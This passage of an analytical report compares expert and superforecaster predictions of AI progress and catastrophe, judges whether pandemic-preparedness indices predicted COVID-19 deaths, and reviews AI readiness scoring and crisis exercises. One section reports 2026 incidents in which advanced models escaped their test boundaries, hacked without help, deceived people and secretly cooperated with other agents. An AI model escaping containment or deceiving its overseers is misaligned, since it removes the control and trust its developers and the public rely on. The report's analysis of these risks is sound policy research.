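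*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme example, in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The collider might have been perfectly safe, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. If there was a one in a billion chance of a flaw in the physics, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if so, the probability of disaster from that alone would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

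One objection is that a flaw could as easily mean that the danger is smaller. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall, so uncertainty mostly pushes it up. For the same reason, uncertainty lowers an estimate near 100 percent, which weakens the case for being certain that AI will kill everybody. Another objection is that no argument can ever remove the doubt. That is true, but a second, independent argument can make it much smaller.

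Allowing for the chance that an expert's argument is flawed has little effect on most of the figures in the AI surveys, because they aren't tiny. If an argument gives a 12 percent chance of catastrophe and has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and the risk is 5 percent if it is flawed, the total risk is 10.6 percent. The effect is large when an argument gives a risk of one in 100,000. If that argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 percent if it is, the total is about one in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

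That 1 percent is itself a guess, though, and for AI there is no history to base it on. A sceptic could guess one in a million instead and still get a very low total. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. An expert who was asked for an overall probability may also have already allowed for the chance of being wrong.

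### Political experts and the 2022 tournament

The best-known test of expert forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock followed 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and collected tens of thousands of their forecasts over about two decades. The experts did little better than well-informed people from outside the field, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts who explained events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

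These results cast doubt on experts' forecasts more than on their descriptions of the present. Tetlock's experts may have known a great deal about how the Soviet government worked in 1988 and still failed to predict what would happen to it. Similarly, an expert on AI policy could be right that a ministry has nobody who can test a model but wrong about the consequences.

Tetlock later helped to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared forecasts by specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants forecast alone, then debated in teams. They earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

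The median AI specialist saw a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a chance of about 2 percent. For extinction, the figures were 3 percent and about 0.4 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither group much. This is surprising, given how readily people in a Delphi study move towards the group's view.

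As an explanation, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will be able to check the answer for decades. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes tournaments of this kind, likewise attributes stalled debates to the lack of reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. An outsider can't tell from the stalemate which side was being stubborn.

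By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 25 percent and superforecasters 10 percent.

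The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

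Short-range accuracy also had no clear relationship with views about long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried about extinction as the rest. A government therefore can't settle the argument about catastrophe by listening to whoever best predicted 2025 benchmark results. But the specialists had a better record on AI progress, and even they expected it to be slower than it was, which makes it harder to dismiss them as believing the hype.

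### Forecasts of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent for 2028, or 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Two of the study's authors also worked on the American national security survey.

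Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models*, reports that an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025, so the danger was at most a few months away when the experts made their forecasts.

They were also fairly optimistic that policy could reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

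A later paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, which gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. The forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

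| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the ranking might not hold up in a larger study.

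In the two studies, experts underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated how much it helps novices with hands-on lab work. The studies also show that conditional forecasts are hard to use. By the time of the later study, AI had matched the virologists' team, so the earlier panel's answers implied a yearly risk of about 1.5 percent. The later panel, asked about a similar outbreak in 2028, gave a median of 0.3 percent and lowered it to 0.2 percent after seeing the trial's results. Its members evidently did not think the test score had raised the risk fivefold. The models used in the trial are now well over a year old, so its result may not hold for current ones.

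### A standing panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. This Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show whether individuals change their minds, which AXA's yearly survey cannot.

To score forecasts about vague or distant events, LEAP sometimes asks members to predict how the panel will vote in a later year. This gives each question a definite answer, but the resulting figures are easy to misread. If members expect 30 percent of the panel to describe progress in 2030 as rapid, they expect most of the panel to choose something else, and the chance that progress will be rapid could be far below 30 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported such figures as probabilities of the events themselves. It revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel,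 after critics pointed out the mistake.

In May and June 2026, the median LEAP expert estimated a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event did happen, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

The Delphi panel put the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 percent. One would expect this figure to be much lower than LEAP's, since it covers a single risk and its threshold for deaths is a million rather than 50. Some of the gap may arise because the Delphi experts could add up losses over five years, while LEAP asked about one event. But a government that commissioned only one of these panels would think expert opinion is more settled than it is.

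LEAP experts also estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 0.08 percent by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. By 2100, the medians are 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. These estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have often misjudged.

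### Errors about the speed of AI progress

At the start of 2025, 421 people who followed AI closely predicted how far it would advance by the end of the year. They were mostly early in their careers and more worried about AI than most people. The table gives some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
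|---|---|---|---|
| Professional cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

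The forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, with cybersecurity the main exception. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, where they expected half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

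LEAP's forecasters had a similar surprise in 2026. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the longest software task that AI can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts like these may become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure.

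Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the group's members, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

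The AI Futures Project then brought its dates forward. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

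In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted much earlier dates for advanced AI than they had less than three months before, in August. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In the same month as the update, Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

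An event given a 4 percent chance should happen one time in 25, so a single such event doesn't prove that the August forecast was badly calibrated. But these forecasters study the question full time, and they had just become more confident. The new forecast also depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't examine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

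The American national security respondents gave their dates before these revisions.

| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
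| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human AI researchers | 2027 |

The 18-year gap between the American respondents' timelines and those of the LEAP experts comes partly from the definitions. "Human-level" is a lower bar than beating nine in ten professionals in every desk job, and LEAP's date also requires most of the panel to agree. LEAP's date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the median expert gave to AI not reaching this level by 2100. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, which was true of the two sources they cite but not of LEAP.

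AI that does research better than people could arrive before AI that can do everything, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2032 for the second could both be right. But Lifland and colleagues also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which makes 2032 look late. A ministry that needs three years to pass a law and hire inspectors would be ready by 2032 but not by 2027. If recent forecasting errors continue in the same direction, experts who rated their government's readiness in 2025 probably allowed it too much time.

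### The containment incidents of 2026

Disclosures in July and August 2026 that advanced models had broken out of their intended boundaries partly tested the panels' warnings. The incidents confirmed that models could do things that had mostly been theoretical concerns, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list as hacking from start to finish without help, deceiving people and secretly cooperating with other agents. They also confirmed that containment can fail at well-funded organisations with expert staff.

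Smaller AI accidents are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe still expected such accidents. An event strongly supports a view only if it was unlikely under the opposing view. Suppose a pessimist had given these accidents a 90 percent chance of happening in 2026, and an optimist, who thinks disasters are very unlikely, had given them 60 percent. Someone undecided between the two should now be 60 percent confident in the pessimist, up from 50 percent.

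The American respondents' median estimate for loss of control within ten years was 33 percent, and the incidents also show how much the assessment of that figure depends on what counts as loss of control. If an agent briefly leaving its test environment counts, the event happened within weeks of the survey's closing date, and most respondents were far too optimistic. If only a lasting escape counts, nobody has shown that it has happened.

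The incidents also did not directly test a government's readiness. They began in developers' and evaluators' own systems, where staff had to notice and stop them. Afterwards, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These requests are consistent with the complaint that officials lack a routine process for such events, but a government with a good process might have made them too. It is also unclear, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, how far the models acted on their own initiative and how far their behaviour resulted from poorly written test instructions.

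### Alternatives to expert judgement

The main defence of expert judgement is that governments have to decide with or without it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large trials to draw on. It argues that officials have to work with rough expert probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. A minister who ignores every estimate because none is reliable, and so spends nothing, is in effect assuming the risk is close to zero.

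Rough figures are also good enough for many decisions. Suppose emergency drills cost A$10 million a year and would halve the damage from an attack that would otherwise cost A$20 billion. The drills are worth the money if the yearly chance of the attack is above 0.1 percent. Experts can therefore agree on the drills if their estimates of that chance range from 1 to 10 percent, but not if they range from 0.01 to 1 percent.

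Extending past trends is a serious alternative to expert judgement where past data exist, as they do for benchmark scores and cybercrime losses. In the 2022 tournament, this method beat individual forecasters, and even the group's median did not clearly outperform it. But it can't be used to estimate the risk of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because it would always predict zero.

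AI systems are becoming another alternative to expert judgement. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, which matter most for preparedness. A government needs to know how much a testing law would reduce the risk, which it can't learn from a forecast of whether parliament will pass one. AI forecasters also have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than people do.

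Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI's technical progress have done much worse on politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will turn out. Preparedness depends on both technical progress and politics, so a panel might correctly predict that models will soon be able to attack water systems and still be wrong about whether a government will react in time.

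Experts are most useful when they can point to something others can check, as several complaints in the American survey do. An outside laboratory could test the complaint about independent evaluation by hiding a dangerous ability in a model and seeing whether the government's evaluators find it. An auditor could test the complaint about warning signs by sending the responsible agencies, without notice, a realistic report that an AI system is escaping control, then recording who replies, how quickly, and what they have the authority to do.

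These checks would make part of an adequacy rating factual and show which experts had judged the government accurately. They wouldn't show whether a government that passed would cope with a real catastrophe, because it can't rehearse for an attack nobody has foreseen.

Near-term forecasts can also be checked. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI's total will show how accurate these forecasts were, but someone who predicts cybercrime losses well may still be a poor judge of how likely a mass poisoning is.

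## Whether readiness ratings predict performance

No AI catastrophe has yet tested the experts' ratings of governments, but COVID-19 tested a similar rating. In October 2019, months before the pandemic, researchers rated almost every country's preparedness for epidemics. Comparing those scores with the deaths that followed measures the rating's predictive validity, which is how closely a rating made beforehand matches later performance.

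### How the Global Health Security Index worked

The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered 140 questions about each country, mostly yes or no, using only public sources such as laws, official websites and news reports. They grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries decided how much each category should count.

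| Category | Weight | US score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 |

The United States' weighted scores add up to 83.5, which put it first. The United Kingdom came second with 77.9. The world average was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. "Risk environment", the category with the least weight, covered political stability, the quality of government, public confidence in government, and background conditions such as poverty and roads.

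Using public sources made the scores easy to check but favoured governments that publish a lot. Index scores had a correlation of 0.78 with a United Nations rating of online government services, but only 0.44 with GDP per person. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Cameron and colleagues acknowledged that some governments keep their biosecurity rules secret and would score too low. They also couldn't measure things that governments rarely document, such as how quickly officials respond once they identify an emergency.

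### The first comparisons with COVID-19

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 mostly wealthy countries on COVID-19 cases, deaths, recoveries and testing up to 15 May 2020. Countries that the index ranked higher for preparedness tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. The United States came 32nd in the comparison and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third on the index, came last, although Australia, fourth on the index, came second. By the same date, the United Kingdom had recorded 495 deaths per million people and the United States 260, while New Zealand, which shared 35th place on the index, had recorded four.

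The comparison was crude. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124 percent and the United Kingdom's at 0.45 percent, which must reflect differences in record-keeping. But the top two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, did little better on deaths alone, ranking 29th and 33rd.

In *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) also tested the World Health Organization's own preparedness assessment. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.82), but countries rated better prepared on either one tended to have slightly more deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO assessment.

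Khalifa, Abbey and colleagues (2021), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of vaccine rollout responses*, again looked at OECD countries and found that the index also did not predict when they would start vaccinating.

### Why later studies found a link

Some of the perverse result came from differences in how well countries counted deaths. A country that can't test for a virus records few deaths from it, so a well-prepared country can look worse because it keeps better records. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites estimates that countries detected only 7 percent of infections worldwide, and that at least three times as many people died as official figures show. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, studied first-wave deaths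 that were missing from official COVID-19 counts. The detection score was the only one of the index's scores that consistently predicted these deaths in their models.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times. By this measure the United States did badly but was far from the worst. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports estimates by *The Economist* in which Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India had more excess deaths per million people than the United States.

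Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 was far deadlier for older people and richer countries tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, therefore divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if its people had died at the same rate as Americans of their age. Suppose two countries of a million people each have 2,000 excess deaths. At American rates, the older country would have had 4,000 and the younger one 500, so their ratios are 0.5 and 4.

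Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. Better-prepared countries lost fewer people than their age structure would suggest, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for income. But a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries, so a country's score was a poor guide to how it would do.

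The result also depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues found the link using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, but it disappeared when they switched to those by the WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that the latter two rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would understate the toll in badly prepared countries. This may well be right, but four of the study's eight authors had been involved in the index, two as co-leaders and two on its expert panel, so independent confirmation would be more convincing.

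Age probably matters most when comparing rich countries that have older populations with poor countries that have younger ones. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found that adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of a selected group of countries.

The correlation also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied major European Union countries plus the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and deaths per person was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. A likely reason is that early death rates depended on where the virus arrived first, while later ones depended more on how governments responded.

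Wealth may explain much of the remaining link between scores and deaths. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened once the researchers separated advanced economies, which averaged 58 on the index, from emerging ones, which averaged 47. Within each group, it was not statistically significant in most years. This suggests that a good part of what the index measured was how developed a country is. Preparedness may still have made a difference among similar countries, since a real link is harder to detect in smaller groups.

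New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) reports that higher index scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess deaths in non-island countries, but not in island ones. Islands can close their borders more easily, which protected some with modest scores, and the index did not capture this advantage.

| Study | Countries | Deaths measured | Did better-prepared countries do better? |
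|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported, to July 2020 | No, slightly worse |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Reported, to July 2021 | Worse at first, better later |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess, 2020–21, adjusted for age | Yes, on one of three estimates |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess, 2020–24 | Yes in 2020–21, but less clearly among similar economies |

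### What the index missed

Of the six categories in the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, risk environment had the strongest link with deaths (−0.59) and the only link that held for all three estimates of excess deaths. The expert panel had given this category the least weight, so the panel misjudged what would matter most, at least for this pandemic.

Better weights would not have corrected the top of the ranking, though. If the panel had doubled the weight of risk environment and reduced the others in proportion, the United States would still have come first, with a score of about 83, and the United Kingdom second, with about 77.

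The index recorded whether a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, but not whether its leaders would use them well. Ledesma and colleagues partly blame the American death toll on conflicting state measures, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. The United States scored zero for public confidence in government, but that was one of five items in an indicator worth 2.4 percent of the index's total, so it could hardly affect the country's rank.

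*Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the *BMJ*, lists failures of political leadership and the dismissal of scientific evidence among the reasons that countries coped badly, and argues that future assessments should consider ten further factors. Stoto and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about rating leadership. They agree that capacity is not enough if nobody uses it effectively, but argue that countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders or public trust. They think an index should identify gaps that a government can fill.

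This is a good defence of the index as a checklist, and its makers have said it is not a forecasting tool. But anyone who wants to know how a country will cope in a crisis needs a forecast. Ratings of AI preparedness would have much the same problem. A minister might have the legal power to withdraw a dangerous model and still hesitate for a week because thousands of businesses depend on it.

The makers have since added questions. According to the GHS Index website, the 2021 edition has 171, including new or revised ones on misinformation and on scaling up testing. These may make the score more useful for a pandemic like COVID-19, but the next pandemic could expose other gaps.

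### Scoring AI readiness from documents

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used a similar method for AI. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and left out military uses of AI. The work was for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, and the contributors included staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European academics.

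Most of the 24 countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, meaning laws, regulators and resources. They were weaker in testing AI systems, in checking that developers keep their safety commitments, and in working out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable controls on how developers deploy AI systems. Richer countries scored higher overall, while upper-middle-income countries and poorer ones had similar total scores but different weaknesses.

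Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a judgement or ranking of any country's ability to govern AI. COVID-19 shows why this warning is sensible. The United States ranked first on the health index, which accurately summarised what the country had on paper but was a very misleading guide to how it would handle the next two years.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a whole society's exposure to AI risks as well as its policies. It assesses vulnerability, meaning background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. It also assesses coping capacity, meaning resources that help straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles of medicine, and adaptive capacity, meaning longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The framework can combine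 public data with questionnaires for officials or experts.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, but did not attempt an overall score. They had no definition of sufficient resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings. For biological risks they drew on the Global Health Security Index, so that part of the trial shares that index's weaknesses. They found no cybersecurity index with useful detailed data.

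The trial still produced a list of things to fix, including medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and the government's own cybersecurity.

### Rules on paper and tested abilities

Qiao and colleagues define readiness by "publicly verifiable arrangements", which can exist without working, although many of the AI indicators have "capacity" in their names. The table lists one indicator from each of their six dimensions.

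| Indicator | What a public document can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | A law is in force | Whether anyone enforces it |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | A testing programme exists | Whether the testers find dangerous abilities |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Companies have a duty to report | Whether they do, and whether anyone acts on it |
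| Incident response and recovery | A plan names the agencies in charge | How fast they would act |
| Permissions and traceability for AI agents | A standard exists | Whether investigators could trace a real agent |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Governments have agreed to cooperate | Whether a warning would arrive in time |

The first row is the clearest example of a rule on paper. Testing, incident response and joint exercises are closer to measures of ability, because a government could publish what its testers found or how a drill went. If it publishes only that a programme exists, researchers can't tell whether the programme is good.

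Some indicators do measure performance. The health index included vaccination rates, which a government can't raise just by publishing a plan. The framework by Gandhi and colleagues includes patch adoption, which is how widely organisations install fixes for known software flaws. For the town with the vulnerable water plant, this would be far more informative than a national cybersecurity strategy. Other measures in the framework are weak proxies. For example, the supply of cybersecurity professionals is estimated from the number of people who use GitHub, a code-sharing site.

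Even an assessment based on documents shows that the countries did best on the things that are easiest to put on paper. Passing a law or naming a regulator takes political agreement, but testing a powerful AI model also takes scarce specialists and access to the model.

### Documents compared with panels

Anyone can check a score based on documents. If a researcher records that a country has no duty to report AI incidents and a lawyer finds one in its laws, the score changes. Before publishing the 2019 health index, its researchers invited all 195 countries to review their results, although only 16 replied. An outsider can't correct an expert's rating of "inadequate" in the same way, because the published figure doesn't show which facts the expert considered.

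But governments can also game a document-based score. If a published crisis plan earns a point, a ministry can get that point with a plan that nobody reads. A panel that includes former officials is harder to fool, since some of them will know that the plan is out of date or that the two agencies it names don't work together. A document-based score may also be too low if a country keeps its preparations secret, for example by testing AI models in a classified laboratory. Only people with inside knowledge would rate that country correctly.

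Researchers could combine the two methods by first establishing which laws, agencies and testing programmes exist, then asking a panel only whether these would work in a described attack. A disagreement between the document score and the panel's rating would show where to investigate. The health index instead took its facts from documents and its weights from experts. Its weakness lay partly in the weights, which depended on the panel's sense of what matters in a crisis.

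Researchers cannot yet test the AI panels' ratings the way they tested the health index, because the Australian and American surveys each concern one government and a correlation requires data from many. They would have to ask panels in dozens of countries the same question about adequacy, then wait for a crisis that affected most of those countries.

They would also need to choose the outcome measure carefully, and preferably in advance, because counting incidents could make the best-prepared governments appear to perform worst. A country with good incident reporting will record more AI incidents than one that doesn't look for them, just as countries that tested more recorded more COVID-19 cases. A country with many AI companies may also have the first serious accidents because it has more advanced systems that can go wrong.

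### Exercises and AI crisis plans

Exercises are a third way to judge readiness. Officials respond to an invented emergency, either by talking it through or by using their real phone lines, systems and legal powers. Observers can then measure what documents leave out and panels can only estimate.

In an exercise on the water attack, a utility engineer might report at 9 a.m. that the pumps were receiving strange commands. Observers would record when the cybersecurity agency realised that an AI model was involved, who took charge, and how long it took to reach someone at the developer who could close the attacker's account. These records would measure speed of response, the gap that American practitioners named most often.

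Cameron and colleagues found in 2019 that exercises were rare even for epidemics. Eighty-five percent of countries showed no evidence of having completed a biological simulation exercise with the WHO in the previous year, and fewer than 5 percent required a test of their emergency operations centre at least once a year.

In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the score for exercising response plans correlated only weakly with excess deaths (−0.12), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. The score reflected whether a country had held exercises, not how its officials performed in them, so it provides little evidence about whether good results in a drill predict good results in a crisis.

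A government also needs a plan before it can test one in an exercise, and few have one for AI. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, written after Australia released its National AI Plan in December 2025, says that China was then the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. China's emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. An index based on documents would give China credit for this, but having a plan doesn't show how well it would work.

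Australia intended to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis arrangements. In their article, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors argue that officials would probably fall back on the plan for cyber incidents, which covers threats to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. That definition would include an attack on a water plant but not a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon, because nobody would have broken into a system. In the chatbot case, it might also be unclear which minister should lead.

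Grundy and Sadler want a dedicated plan that settles in advance who can restrict access to a model, roll back an AI service or ask a data centre to cut off a customer. They also want regular exercises that include AI developers and foreign governments, since the model and the company may both be overseas.

Qiao and colleagues found that cross-border risk notification and exercises still lagged behind other capabilities in August 2026. No government appears to have published results from an exercise on an AI crisis. National AI institutes have run joint tests of AI agents, but these assess the agents, not how ministries would respond to an emergency.

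Published exercise results could overstate how prepared a government is. An agency that designs its own exercise can choose a scenario it expects to handle, and an agency that does badly has a reason to keep the report secret. Officials who know the date can clear their diaries and reread the plan beforehand. An exercise is also a poor test of political leadership. If a civil servant plays the prime minister, the exercise doesn't show whether the real one would listen to the experts or shut down a popular AI service a month before an election.

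## From "experts say inadequate" to "government should do more"

In its press release about the Australian survey, Australians for AI Safety moved from the experts' ratings of current measures to the need for an Australian AI Act. An argument of this kind has four premises:

1. Experts rate current measures inadequate.
2. Their ratings are accurate.
3. The shortfall matters enough to act on.
4. Government action would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

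| Premise | What researchers asked about | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate measures inadequate | Five threats in Australia, and AI in US nuclear systems | Most other threats and governments |
| The ratings are accurate | Nothing directly | Checks against audits, exercises or real crises |
| The shortfall matters enough | Likelihood, severity and, in the American survey, acceptable risk | Other uses of the same public money |
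| Action would help at an acceptable cost | Harm with and without extra measures, and the effectiveness of safeguards | What a specific law would cost or achieve |

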